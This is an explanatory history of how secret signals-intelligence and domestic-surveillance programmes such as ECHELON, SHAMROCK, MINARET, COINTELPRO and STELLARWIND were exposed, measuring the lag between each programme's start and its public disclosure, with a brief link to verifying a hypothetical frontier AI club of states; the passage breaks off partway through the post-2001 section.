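# How secret state surveillance and cyber programmes came to light, and how long it took

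## What counts as coming to light, and how is the delay measured?

Many governments secretly intercept communications and break into computers, often through the same agencies, and outsiders tend to learn of it late. Signals intelligence means collecting information from other people's transmissions, such as phone calls, e-mails, faxes, radio traffic and radar. State hacking means a government's operators getting into other people's computers and networks to copy data, keep a way back in, or do damage.

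In the United States the main body for signals intelligence is the National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman created in 1952. *The National Security Agency* (Richelson, 2000), a set of declassified papers edited for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, shows how the work is divided. The NSA's director controls signals intelligence for the whole government, except for some work by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which spies abroad, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which handles security and federal crime at home.

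Britain kept the existence of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), its counterpart to the NSA, secret until May 1976. That month the journalists Duncan Campbell and Mark Hosenball published what Campbell calls the first story about it (*GCHQ and Me*, 2015). They used phone books, other open sources and help from former NSA staff. The government ordered Hosenball out of the country. Police arrested Campbell the following February, and he faced up to 30 years in prison before the prosecution dropped its espionage charges at trial.

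### Four dates

A secret programme rarely has a single day on which it comes to light. Four dates matter, and they can lie decades apart:

- the start of the programme, which may mean the decision to build it or the day it began to work;
- the first credible public report, from which a careful reader could learn that the programme exists and roughly what it does;
- the first documentary proof, when outsiders can read papers from inside the programme that settle the matter;
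- official acknowledgement, the responsible government's own admission that the programme existed.

A programme is exposed when outsiders can credibly know that it exists and roughly what it does. This is usually the date of the first credible report. The exposure lag is the time from the programme's start to its exposure. A lag figure means little unless the reader knows which two dates were used, because two writers can choose different dates for the same programme and get very different lags without either being wrong.

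### ECHELON

ECHELON is a useful test case because all its dates are open to argument. The signals intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) ran the system to intercept civilian satellite traffic. The five countries share such work under the UKUSA pact. From 1965 the Intelsat satellites carried telephone calls, telexes and faxes between continents. A satellite beams its signal over a wide area, so anyone with a large enough dish in the right place can receive it. At the listening stations, computers known as Dictionaries compared the intercepted messages with lists of keywords and addresses and forwarded the matches to the agency that had asked for them.

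According to an NSA newsletter leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, the agency set up FROSTING, an umbrella programme for satellite interception, in 1966. FROSTING had two parts, TRANSIENT for Soviet satellites and ECHELON for Intelsat. In 1966 the agency was probably still planning interception rather than doing much of it. The New Zealand writer Nicky Hager dated the start of Intelsat interception to the 1970s. The earliest firm operating date is for the second station, at Yakima in Washington State, which began work on 4 May 1973 and reached full capability in October 1974, according to *NSA*, a page on Campbell's own website. The first station, at Bude in Cornwall, must have started earlier, but Campbell gives no exact date for it.

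Campbell's article in the *New Statesman*, a British political weekly, on 12 August 1988 is usually considered the first public report. His main source was Margaret Newsham, a computer systems manager who had worked for an NSA contractor at Menwith Hill, the agency's large base in Yorkshire. She gave him some of the plans for the system, and he checked them against photographs of the dishes at Bude. Richelson notes that James Bamford's book *The Puzzle Palace* (1982) had already revealed that a naval station at Sugar Grove in West Virginia was intercepting Intelsat traffic. Bamford's readers could have known about the interception six years before Campbell's article, but they would not have had the name or the plans for a worldwide network.

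One can also argue for a later date. Campbell himself says that the 1988 article got little attention and that the press and Congress did not pursue the subject for a decade. ABC News interviewed Newsham in 1992 but never broadcast the interview. In a tribute to Newsham, Campbell (2000) doubts that ECHELON would have come to serious public notice without Hager's book *Secret Power* (1996), which drew on sources inside New Zealand's signals agency. The European Parliament (2014), in a study from its archives, also credits press reports from the second half of the 1990s with revealing the network.

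Documentary proof is also hard to establish. In 1998 and 1999 Richelson used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records, to obtain military papers that mention ECHELON. One was a 1991 Navy order instructing the commander at Sugar Grove to "maintain and operate an ECHELON site". But Reinhold, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, pointed out that "echelon" is also an ordinary word for a subordinate level of an organisation, and that the sentence made sense with that meaning.

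The European Parliament then set up a committee, which spent a year on the question. Its rapporteur, Schmid (2001), judged in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* that the American papers "do not constitute proof" but gave compelling clues when read with other evidence. He concluded in July 2001 that the existence of the system was "no longer in doubt". The papers that settled the question came out on 3 August 2015, nine days short of 27 years after Campbell's article. In one of them, from 2005, an NSA employee wrote "yes, there is an ECHELON system".

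That sentence appeared in an internal newsletter, so it was not an acknowledgement. Schmid's finding was not one either, because the European Parliament did not run the system. The closest to an acknowledgement came from Australia in 1999, when the head of its signals agency, Martin Brady, confirmed in a letter to a television programme that the agency co-operated with its counterparts under UKUSA. Telepolis treated this as an admission of ECHELON in *Australia first to admit "we're part of global surveillance system"*, although the words it quotes from Brady do not include the name. Howard reported in *Australian Govt Confirms Global Spy Agency Exists* that Bill Blick, the inspector-general who oversaw the Australian services, went further and told the BBC that the agency was part of the network. The NSA and GCHQ were still declining to comment in August 2015.

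The table gives the lag for each choice. The month of the 1966 start is not known, so the lags in that column are the difference between the calendar years. Those in the other column are rounded to the nearest year.

| Exposure date chosen | Years from 1966 (programme set up) | Years from May 1973 (Yakima working) |
|---|---|---|
| Bamford's book, 1982 | 16 | 9 |
| Campbell's article, August 1988 | 22 | 15 |
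| Hager's book, 1996 | 30 | 23 |
| Australian confirmations, 1999 | 33 | 26 |
| Navy order on the Archive's website, January 2000 | 34 | 27 |
| Schmid's report, July 2001 | 35 | 28 |
| NSA documents, August 2015 | 49 | 42 |
| American or British acknowledgement | none after 49 | none after 42 |

So the programme stayed secret for nine years or for half a century, depending on which dates are used. By the definition of exposure above, the best single date for its exposure is August 1988, 22 years after the programme was created and 15 years after Yakima opened. Campbell had a source with first-hand access and internal documents, and could point to antennas that anyone could go and see.

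One difficulty with this answer is that credibility is easier to judge in hindsight than at the time. In 2000 and early 2001, several European states looked into ECHELON and disagreed. A French parliamentary committee concluded that it existed, and the Dutch government thought its existence highly likely. An Italian parliamentary committee reported that its hearings had "largely ruled out" an integrated system of that name. Belgium's two intelligence services had found out about ECHELON only from public documents.

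Some of the doubt was reasonable, because false claims were circulating with the true ones. On "Jam Echelon Day" in October 1999, people around the world filled their e-mails and phone calls with supposed keywords. Yet *After 27 Years, Reporter Who Exposed ECHELON Finds Vindication in Snowden Archive* (The Intercept, 2015) reports that the Snowden documents contain no evidence that the NSA routinely scanned speech for keywords at that time. Campbell himself complained in *Inside Echelon* that much of what people had written about the system was exaggerated or wrong.

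The end date should therefore depend on the question. The first credible report is the right date for measuring how long a government can keep a programme from every outsider. Working out when other governments could have acted on the knowledge requires a later date, which for ECHELON is about 2000. Both measures cover only programmes that have surfaced, so any collection of them is biased towards short delays (truncation).

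### How secrets get out

Exposure routes, the ways in which a secret leaves the circle of people meant to hold it, fall into six groups:

- official inquiry, when a court, legislature or review body investigates and publishes what it finds;
- insider disclosure, when somebody with authorised access tells a journalist or the public;
- theft and publication, when somebody steals the material and puts it online;
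- detection by victims or security companies, who find traces of an intrusion;
- a rival state, which announces what its own services have discovered;
- voluntary release, when the government itself publishes or declassifies, sometimes because the law obliges it to answer a request.

Insiders revealed most of what became public about ECHELON: Newsham in 1988, Hager's New Zealand sources in 1996, and Snowden, through his documents, in 2015. Snowden counts as an insider because his job gave him access to the documents, though he copied them without permission. Richelson's Navy order was released voluntarily. The official inquiry came late and relied heavily on what journalists and former employees had already revealed, partly because the European Parliament had no power over an American agency. When its delegation travelled to Washington, the NSA and other agencies cancelled their appointments.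 An NSA official later wrote that the agency's interests "were protected throughout the ordeal".

No victim discovered ECHELON through a trace on the line, because a dish that only receives signals leaves none. Somebody may notice hacking, however, because an intruder has to run something on the victim's machine or pass through the victim's network.

### A capability and its use

Outsiders can learn that a government is able to intercept satellite calls without learning whose calls it listened to or what it did with them. In the case of ECHELON, they came to understand the system's capability fairly well but learned very little about how it was used.

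Part of the reason is that interception stations are large and people live next to them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Naval Spy Post Keeps an Ear to the Air*, residents near Sugar Grove helped explain to a reporter what the staff there did. Schmid's committee identified likely stations by the size and type of their antennas and by who could get in. But the records of how stations are used are lists of search terms and files of intercepted messages, which can't be seen from outside.

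The evidence that emerged about how the system was used was mostly testimony. Newsham said that a colleague at Menwith Hill had let her listen to a live call from inside the US Senate, and she recognised the voice of Senator Strom Thurmond. She told the House intelligence committee early in 1988, and an Ohio newspaper printed the story that July. According to Campbell, the committee made no substantive investigation. One overheard call cannot show whether the NSA had targeted Thurmond or intercepted him by accident, although Newsham believed the system's design indicated that American politicians were targeted deliberately.

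Europeans worried most about the charge that the NSA passed foreign companies' secrets to their American competitors. Campbell gave the committee documents showing that a US government office had helped American firms win contracts. Schmid accepted that the office had intervened, but called it speculation that its success rested on intercepted messages. Bamford testified that in 20 years of research he had never found the NSA handing intelligence to US companies. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, said publicly that the United States did spy on business in Europe to catch bribery and breaches of sanctions, but did not pass the results to firms. Schmid concluded that no case of commercial misuse "has been substantiated". This is weaker than a finding that none occurred, which the committee had no means of establishing. The 2015 documents did not help much here, since Campbell draws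 on them for ECHELON's origin, funding, stations and filtering software.

Even a member of the group may know little about how its partners use a shared system. Telepolis reported that about 80 per cent of the messages intercepted at the Australian station at Kojarena went automatically to the CIA or the NSA without anyone in Australia reading them. Hager told Schmid's committee much the same about Britain and Bude. The Australian government disputed the general point. Brady wrote that the government had full knowledge of everything done at facilities it shared with the Americans.

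This history is relevant to the proposal for a frontier AI club, a hypothetical small group of states that alone may develop the most capable AI, while agreement or pressure bars other states from it. Misuse means using that exclusive capability outside the purposes or limits that its holders have publicly accepted. By this definition, the NSA would have misused ECHELON if it had passed a Belgian exporter's prices to an American rival, but not if it had listened to the exporter to check on sanctions, because Woolsey had openly defended that practice. The Five Eyes were also a small group of states with a powerful shared capability, and they had strong reasons to keep quiet about how they used it. Since no frontier AI club exists, the closest available evidence is how long outsiders took to learn of earlier programmes, and from whom they learned.

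## How did the American domestic spying of 1945 to 1975 come out?

From the end of the Second World War until 1975, American intelligence agencies secretly watched people in their own country, and sometimes harassed them. Most of what the public knows about this came out between 1970 and 1976. Four programmes matter most here:

- SHAMROCK, in which the NSA and the Army units that preceded it collected copies of international telegrams from three telegraph companies;
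- MINARET, in which the NSA searched the messages it intercepted for the names of particular Americans, many of them active in the anti-war and civil rights movements;
- COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups, among them the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan and the Black Panthers;
- HTLINGUAL, in which the CIA opened letters travelling between the United States and the Soviet Union.

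Of the four programmes, only the two run by the NSA were largely unknown before the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976 chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. Popular accounts credit the Committee with uncovering all four. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, a short history from a centre for the study of legislative oversight, wrongly lists them all among operations that "had been unknown to both Congress and the public". The Committee was itself created because of earlier disclosures.

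### The disclosures before the Committee

Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, made the first of these disclosures in January 1970, in an article for the *Washington Monthly*. The Army had begun keeping track of protesters in about 1966, to prepare for riots it might have to help put down. The work grew until more than 1,500 operatives were watching or infiltrating political groups and feeding names into a shared computer database. The programme had been secret for about four years and was still running when Pyle wrote. Other reporters took up the story, and Pentagon officials cut the programme back. Senator Sam Ervin still held hearings on it in 1971.

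On 8 March 1971 a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into the Bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania. The burglars took about 1,000 documents and passed them to news organisations. One document contained the word COINTELPRO without explaining it. Seven weeks later J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme, and Today in Civil Liberties History's *1971 April 28* gives the burglary as the reason. (The same page notes continuing doubts about whether the illegal actions stopped in practice.)

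At that point the public knew little more than a code name. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and fought the FBI in court for 18 months to get them. Today in Civil Liberties History's *1973 December 6* dates the programme's first exposure to that day, 17 years and nine months after a National Security Council meeting approved it in March 1956. By late 1974, before the Church Committee existed, a House subcommittee was discussing an official report on COINTELPRO.

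The CIA's secrets came out through a list the agency had made itself. In the spring of 1973 its director, James Schlesinger, learned that CIA officers had dealt with the White House unit behind the Watergate break-in. On 9 May he ordered all employees to report anything that might have violated the agency's charter. The replies filled several hundred pages, which people in the agency called the "family jewels". Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, told the congressional committees that oversaw the CIA about the collection, and soon afterwards Seymour Hersh of the New York Times started working on the story.

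Hersh published on 22 December 1974. He described a "massive, illegal" CIA operation against the anti-war movement, which the agency had begun in August 1967 to look for foreign backing. His source is still unknown. (The Levin Center describes the article as an exposure of assassination attempts, which is a mistake.)

President Ford responded on 4 January 1975 by appointing a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, partly to head off an inquiry by Congress. But the Senate voted 82 to 4 that month to set up its own committee. The committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

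### How the Committee found SHAMROCK

Hersh's story was about the CIA and the burglars' documents were about the FBI, but nobody had published anything comparable about the NSA. The Committee assigned two of its staff, Peter Fenn and L. Britt Snider, to investigate that agency. Snider was a 30-year-old lawyer who had worked on Ervin's Army inquiry. His memoir *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, which he wrote as the CIA's inspector general, describes how little information they had to work from.

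The investigators first asked Congress's research service for everything on the public record about the NSA. It sent one paragraph from a government manual and a magazine article that was plainly wrong. The two Senate committees that handled the agency's annual funding each had only one staff member cleared for NSA information, and neither staff member had heard of any abuse.

Some retired NSA employees agreed to talk, but the worst they could report was unfairly assigned parking spaces and a few colleagues who had cheated on their hours. Snider concluded that the agency was so strictly compartmented that only the right person could help him, and he had no way to find out who that was, not even an organisation chart. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, arranged briefings. The two men learned a good deal about the agency's work from them but found nothing to investigate.

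The Committee's lead on the NSA came from the CIA's "family jewels", a copy of which the Rockefeller Commission sent it in May 1975. The file contained two references to the NSA. The first was to an office in New York that the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. The second was to a CIA request that the NSA monitor certain Americans in the anti-war movement. Snider investigated the first and Fenn the second.

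The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* explains that the CIA knew about the New York office because of a change in recording technology. The telegraph companies had used punched paper tape, and NSA couriers could carry the used reels away. In the 1960s two of the companies, RCA Global and ITT World Communications, switched to magnetic tape and wanted their reels back the same day, so couriers had to make a daily round trip between New York and the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. In 1966 Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director, asked the CIA for a place in New York to make the copies. The CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape business, and kept it until August 1973, when its general counsel grew uneasy about operating inside the United States. If the CIA had not provided the office, the family jewels would probably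 have contained no trace of SHAMROCK.

Even with the lead, Snider made no progress for three months. He asked the NSA about the office in early June and heard nothing for weeks. In July the Committee sent written questions. The agency replied that the subject was too sensitive for anyone except Church and the senior Republican, John Tower, and Snider could not get the two senators together for a briefing.

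A leak to the press ended the deadlock. Horrock (1975) reported on the front page of the New York Times, in *National Security Agency Reported Eavesdropping On Most Private Cables*, that the agency eavesdropped on virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages entering and leaving the country. His unnamed sources said that its computers sorted the contents for intelligence. Snider thinks the leak came from the Committee, most likely from its staff, although the Committee never proved who was responsible. After the story appeared, the NSA arranged a briefing to give its side. Snider's memoir dates the article to 8 August, but the newspaper page is headed 31 August. The later date fits the Committee's chronology better, because the NSA first gave the Committee detailed information in early September.

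The NSA's briefer confirmed that for many years the agency had received most of the international telegrams leaving New York. He said that in practice nobody looked at the ones American citizens sent, because the analysts were too busy with the rest. He did not know when or how the programme had started, or who had approved it. He thought Tordella, who had retired the year before, was probably the only living person who would know the whole story.

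Tordella agreed to see Snider at his home on a Sunday in September and talked into the evening. He said SHAMROCK had continued the military censorship of the war years, when the companies gave military intelligence copies of foreign telegrams. He believed that someone had assured the companies in the early days of President Truman's approval, but he did not know whether anyone had told any later president. One manager had run the programme from 1952 until 1970, when a second man took over. Tordella sometimes heard nothing about it for years.

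He also corrected the briefer on the most important point, saying that in a few cases the NSA had used the names of Americans to pick out their messages and had sorted the telegrams by those names. The Committee later established that electronic sorting had made this possible by 1964. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

Schlesinger, who had moved from the CIA to become secretary of defense, had already ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975, the month the family jewels reached the Committee. Snider asked the briefer whether the Committee's interest was the reason. "Not really," the briefer answered, explaining that the programme had stopped producing much of value. In a fuller explanation to the Committee, the NSA also cited the growing risk of exposure. No document links the closure to the Committee's lead, but the timing makes it hard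 to believe the inquiry played no part.

### The fight over publication

The Committee knew about SHAMROCK but did not yet know whether it could make the programme public. On 16 September its chief counsel sent the Pentagon an outline of what a public hearing on the NSA might cover, and expressed "strong confidence" that the two sides could agree amicably (Schwarz, 1975). On 7 October Attorney General Edward Levi asked Church, on the president's behalf, to postpone the hearings planned for the next two days. A House subcommittee under Bella Abzug was investigating the same matter. On the morning of her first hearing, 23 October, the NSA (1975) wrote to remind her that matters of importance to national security were at stake.

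Ford made concessions reluctantly. The White House (1975) recorded his decisions on 28 October, and the first begins "If we cannot avoid an open hearing on NSA". His administration let Allen testify about the watch list but would not let anyone testify about SHAMROCK.

Much of the argument was about whether to name the three companies. Snider had recommended leaving them out. He argued that they had acted from patriotism and taken no payment, and that publicity would bring lawsuits and make other firms unwilling to help the intelligence agencies. Tordella had made the same case to him, somewhat heatedly. Schwarz disagreed because he thought the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy, and he kept the names in the draft.

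On 28 October Church obtained the Committee's agreement to publish, without a vote and with barely a quorum present. Republican members who had missed the meeting protested, and Ford telephoned senators himself. Allen testified in public on 29 October. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*, the printed record of the hearing, records Church's remark that nobody from the NSA had appeared at an open Senate hearing in the agency's 23 years. After Allen finished, Church described SHAMROCK in general terms without naming the companies. Tower and two other Republicans objected, and while arguing they revealed that Truman had approved the programme.

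Levi then appealed to the Committee in person. After he left the room, several senators asked why a programme that had ended should be kept secret to spare three companies embarrassment. The Senate resolution that created the Committee allowed it to release classified information by majority vote, and the members voted largely on party lines to publish. On 6 November Church read the report into the record, including the names of RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International. The administration had refused to send witnesses. Snider knew of no other case of a congressional committee voting to publish information that a president insisted was classified.

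### What the companies had known

The argument for protecting the companies rested on their good faith. They had told the Committee that they could find no record of any agreement and had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign messages. The NSA had assured the Committee that it had examined all its documents on SHAMROCK. In March 1976, after the Committee had finished investigating, the Pentagon reported that an NSA employee had found a file on the programme. Nine more papers turned up in the National Archives in April. Snider found the timing "highly suspicious", but could not pursue it because the Committee was about to close.

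These late papers contained most of what the Committee learned about how the programme began. In August 1945 two Army representatives went to New York to ask the companies for access to foreign governments' telegrams. ITT refused. Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The Army men then suggested to ITT that it would not want to be the only company to refuse, and its president agreed on a similar condition. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but all three companies had joined by 9 October. The Committee found no evidence that the attorney general had given the assurance they wanted.

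According to the Army's report, the executives feared that the arrangement was illegal and that the communications workers' union, which had often reported small breaches of the rules, would find out and disclose it. To keep the union from finding out, the companies let only two or three people in each firm know about the operation. In 1947 they demanded a promise that the government would not prosecute them. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave it but warned that he could not bind his successors. His successor renewed the promise in 1949.

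The companies do seem not to have known about the later use of American names, since nobody at the NSA told them, but they never asked either. As the people who had made the arrangement left, their successors assumed that it was valid and carried on. According to NSA documents, a vice president of Western Union International came across a microfilm machine in the company's transmission room in February 1968. An NSA courier told the company that he was from the Department of Defense and did not know what the arrangement was based on. The company went on supplying some telegrams until 1972.

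Company employees in Washington believed the telegrams they handed over went to the FBI. This may explain why the first press report pointed to the wrong agency. The New York Daily News reported on 22 July 1975, almost six weeks before Horrock, that American agents were reading embassies' cables. Its follow-up the next day was about an investigation of the FBI.

The late papers also show that at least two members of Congress knew something of the arrangement 27 years before Church described it in public. In June 1948 Forrestal's office tried to get the law changed so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. Officials told the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees about the government's position with the telegraph companies. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but the Pentagon did not want a debate on the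 Senate floor and the bill went no further.

### The watch list

Fenn's lead eventually led to MINARET. The NSA's watch lists gave analysts names and phrases to look for in intercepted traffic. Most of the names were foreign, but some Americans appeared from the early 1960s, in connection with travel to Cuba or threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American peace and Black Power groups. A senior NSA official called this request "unprecedented".

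Over the next six years the NSA and other agencies put about 1,200 American names on the list, and the FBI supplied about 950 of them. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports on what it found. A separate list of 450 Americans suspected of drug trafficking led to about 1,900 more. The Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them.

The NSA named the programme MINARET in July 1969 and ordered its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. The reports carried no serial numbers and did not go into the normal files. The agency asked some recipients to destroy them or send them back within two weeks, a precaution it did not take even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence. Most of the messages were personal and innocuous. The Committee concluded that the NSA was so secretive because the targets were Americans.

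A criminal case nearly exposed the NSA's watch list in 1973. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. Courts were also starting to make prosecutors reveal electronic surveillance of defendants. When Assistant Attorney General Henry Petersen asked the agencies about surveillance of the defendants in the case, he learned that the NSA had intercepted some of their messages, and he heard of the watch list for the first time. The government dropped the prosecution so that it would not have to describe the programme in court. On 1 October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the list's legality was questionable, and that autumn the agency stopped accepting American names.

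In his prepared statement for the NSA (1975), Allen described an operation that had run from 1967 to 1973. The public learned of it from his testimony on 29 October 1975, two years after it ended, so exposure and official acknowledgement came on the same day.

He gave numbers, but some of the names took decades longer to come out. Burr (2017), in *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens*, used newly declassified papers to show that the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and the actor Donald Sutherland had been on the NSA's watch list. Burr also found that the NSA, in its official history, had confused the watch list with a separate collection of files on about 73,000 Americans. This is a reason to be cautious about the Levin Center's statement that Church himself was on the watch list.

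### Which programmes did the Committee uncover?

HTLINGUAL became public before the Committee's public hearings. Hersh mentioned the inspection of mail in December 1974, and the Rockefeller Commission described the programme in June 1975, including that three postmasters general and one attorney general had known of it to varying degrees. The safest exposure date is therefore June 1975, three months before those hearings began.

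The CIA's mail-opening programme started in New York in 1952. In 1955 James Angleton, the head of CIA counterintelligence, proposed opening about 400 letters a month. By the time the programme ended in 1973, the CIA had opened more than 215,000 letters, an average of about 850 a month, and had recorded the names on the envelopes of 2.7 million. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) counted twelve mail-opening programmes run by the CIA and FBI since 1940.

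The Church Committee mostly added evidence of how the CIA had used the mail programme and what its officers had known. The Washington Post (1975) reported on 25 September that investigators had found letters of elected politicians, including Hubert Humphrey, among those the CIA had opened. The CIA's director of security told the Committee that he had known throughout his time in the post that the project was illegal. The Committee also published a CIA memorandum from April 1965 about HTLINGUAL and a congressional subcommittee's hearings on mail tampering, after which the programme continued for eight years.

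The table gives the dates for all four programmes. The HTLINGUAL lag is the difference between calendar years, because the month it started is uncertain. The other lags are counted from the month shown and rounded to the nearest year.

| Programme | Start | End | Scale | Exposure | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | May 1975 | about 150,000 telegrams reviewed a month in its last years | Horrock's article, August 1975 | 30 |
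| HTLINGUAL | 1952 | 1973 | over 215,000 letters opened | Rockefeller Commission, June 1975 | 23 |
| COINTELPRO | March 1956 | April 1971 | at least six groups or movements targeted | Stern's documents, December 1973 | 18 |
| MINARET | October 1967 | autumn 1973 | about 1,200 American names | Allen's testimony, October 1975 | 8 |

The lags could be measured using other dates. MINARET's lag is 13 years if counted from the first American names, in about 1962. SHAMROCK's is about 30 years whether it is counted to the Daily News story, Horrock's article or Church's statement in November.

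The Senate Historical Office makes a narrower claim than the Levin Center. It names only SHAMROCK and MINARET as programmes the public had never heard of before the Committee's work, and this is accurate. Newspapers printed parts of the SHAMROCK story first, but the most important article probably came from the Committee's own staff. The Committee confirmed and documented what others had already revealed about COINTELPRO and HTLINGUAL.

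Unlike the European Parliament's inquiry into ECHELON, the Committee could question the responsible officials under oath and read internal files. It learned how many Americans were on the watch list, which agencies had put them there and whose letters the CIA had opened. Its knowledge still had gaps, because the NSA had already destroyed the watch list reports from before the autumn of 1969.

The public learned of all four programmes only after they had ended, three and a half months later for SHAMROCK and about two years or more later for the others. Fear of exposure helped end each one. Hoover closed COINTELPRO after the burglary, and the NSA dropped American names from its watch list partly because it expected trials to reveal its methods. Schlesinger stopped the mail opening after Colby, then his head of operations, advised him that the results did not justify the political risk. The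 NSA cited the risk of exposure among its reasons for ending SHAMROCK. Of the programmes described here, only the Army's surveillance was clearly still running when a journalist or former insider described it in print.

The disclosures changed the rules for later programmes. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve warrants for electronic surveillance inside the United States.

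## How did the surveillance programmes begun after 2001 come out?

Under the 1978 law, the NSA needed a warrant from the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to eavesdrop on people inside the United States. On 4 October 2001, just over three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the agency to do so without one. The NSA called the programme STELLARWIND. It had several parts, and outsiders learned of them at different times between 2005 and 2013.

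### What Bush authorised

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), an unfinished history by the agency's internal watchdog, lists four kinds of data that Bush allowed the NSA to collect. They were the content of phone calls, the content of internet messages (mainly e-mail), and the metadata of each. The metadata of a call includes the two numbers and the duration, but not what anyone said.

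The NSA's rules for collecting content were much stricter than its rules for metadata. It could listen to a call or read an e-mail only if it had probable cause to believe that one of the parties was in Afghanistan or was involved in international terrorism. Up to January 2007 it collected content from about 37,700 phone numbers and e-mail addresses, 8 per cent of which belonged to targets in the United States. It collected metadata in bulk, including the records of people under no suspicion. An analyst would start from a suspect's number, find every number in contact with it, and usually repeat the search for each of those numbers.

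David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, wrote the authorisations and usually delivered them to the NSA himself. General Michael Hayden, the agency's director, kept them in a safe, and most of the staff who carried them out could not read them. The inspector general blamed this restriction for two early violations of their terms. Despite the secrecy, the NSA had cleared 3,033 people for the programme by January 2007.

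STELLARWIND depended on phone companies, much as SHAMROCK had on telegraph companies. Three phone companies, which the draft does not name, gave it access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the country.

In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the bulk collection of internet metadata was illegal. Bush first renewed the programme without the attorney general's signature, then backed down, and the NSA stopped collecting the metadata on 26 March. The secret court allowed the collection to resume in July. Deputy attorney general James Comey and several colleagues had nearly resigned over the dispute, but the public knew nothing about it.

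### The story the New York Times held

James Risen covered intelligence for the New York Times. His memoir *The Biggest Secret* (The Intercept, 2018) describes how he got the story. In the spring of 2004, a source hinted at the biggest secret they had ever heard but was too nervous to say more. Late that summer, the same source outlined the whole programme to him, including the warrantless wiretaps and the collection of millions of Americans' phone and e-mail records. A second source confirmed it.

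Eric Lichtblau, who covered the Justice Department and sat next to Risen, had been hearing similar things. One of his sources was Thomas Tamm, a lawyer at the department. Tamm first contacted him in the summer of 2004, according to a Newsweek account cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* (2020) notes that Tamm had no clearance for the programme and could not explain its full extent.

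The two reporters had a draft by the autumn. Risen telephoned Hayden and read him the opening paragraphs. Hayden gasped, then said that whatever the NSA was doing was legal and effective. The administration then tried to stop the story. In October 2004 it sent Hayden and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to tell people at the paper some details of the programme, according to an internal NSA memorandum, *CI-030-05 Close Out for "Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers without Courts"* (2005). The acting head of the CIA told Risen and his bureau chief, Philip Taubman, only that if such a programme existed, newspapers shouldn't write about it.

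Bill Keller, the executive editor, turned the story down a week or two before the presidential election in November 2004. In 2006 he acknowledged that the decisive discussion took place on the eve of the election. Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* (2006) reports his explanation that the sources had not been "well-placed and credible" enough on the question of legality. The reporters tried again after the election. Hayden invited Taubman to NSA headquarters and let him talk to those running the programme, and Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, asked him not to publish. Taubman recalls in Washingtonian (2012) that the administration had persuaded him and Keller of the danger. The Times rejected the story again in mid-December.

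Risen then put the story in a book, which his publisher planned to release in January 2006. When he told his editors, Taubman accused him of insubordination. But Jill Abramson, the managing editor, says she had already warned Keller that the editors would look like idiots if they were still holding the story when the book came out. The paper reopened the story in the autumn of 2005. Officials had assured the editors that the NSA collected only metadata and did not read or listen to anything without a warrant. The reporters eventually convinced the editors that this was false, and Keller says learning this began to change his mind. Only the book set a deadline, but both it and the deception pushed the editors towards publishing, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

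On 5 December 2005 Bush asked the paper's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, in person not to print the story. Days later Lichtblau heard that the White House had considered asking a court to block publication, and the editors decided to print at once. The article appeared on 16 December, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by James Risen and Eric Lichtblau* reproduces it. In the article, the paper said it had delayed publication "for a year". The delay was about 14 months counting from the October 2004 draft, more than a quarter of the time between Bush's order and the article.

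The article revealed that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants on up to 500 people in the United States at any one time, and on 5,000 to 7,000 abroad. It dated the president's order to 2002, several months too late. It did not mention the bulk collection of phone and e-mail records, although Risen's first source had told him about it. The paper said it had left out some information that officials considered useful to terrorists, but did not say what kind.

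Bush admitted the eavesdropping in a radio address the next day. He called it the Terrorist Surveillance Program, a name that covered only the collection of content, and did not mention the other surveillance.

### The call records and the San Francisco exchange

On 11 May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had built a massive database of Americans' phone calls. According to the paper, the agency had asked telephone companies soon after the attacks for their customers' complete calling histories, with regular updates. AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed. Qwest had refused after its lawyers asked the NSA to go to the secret court and the agency declined.

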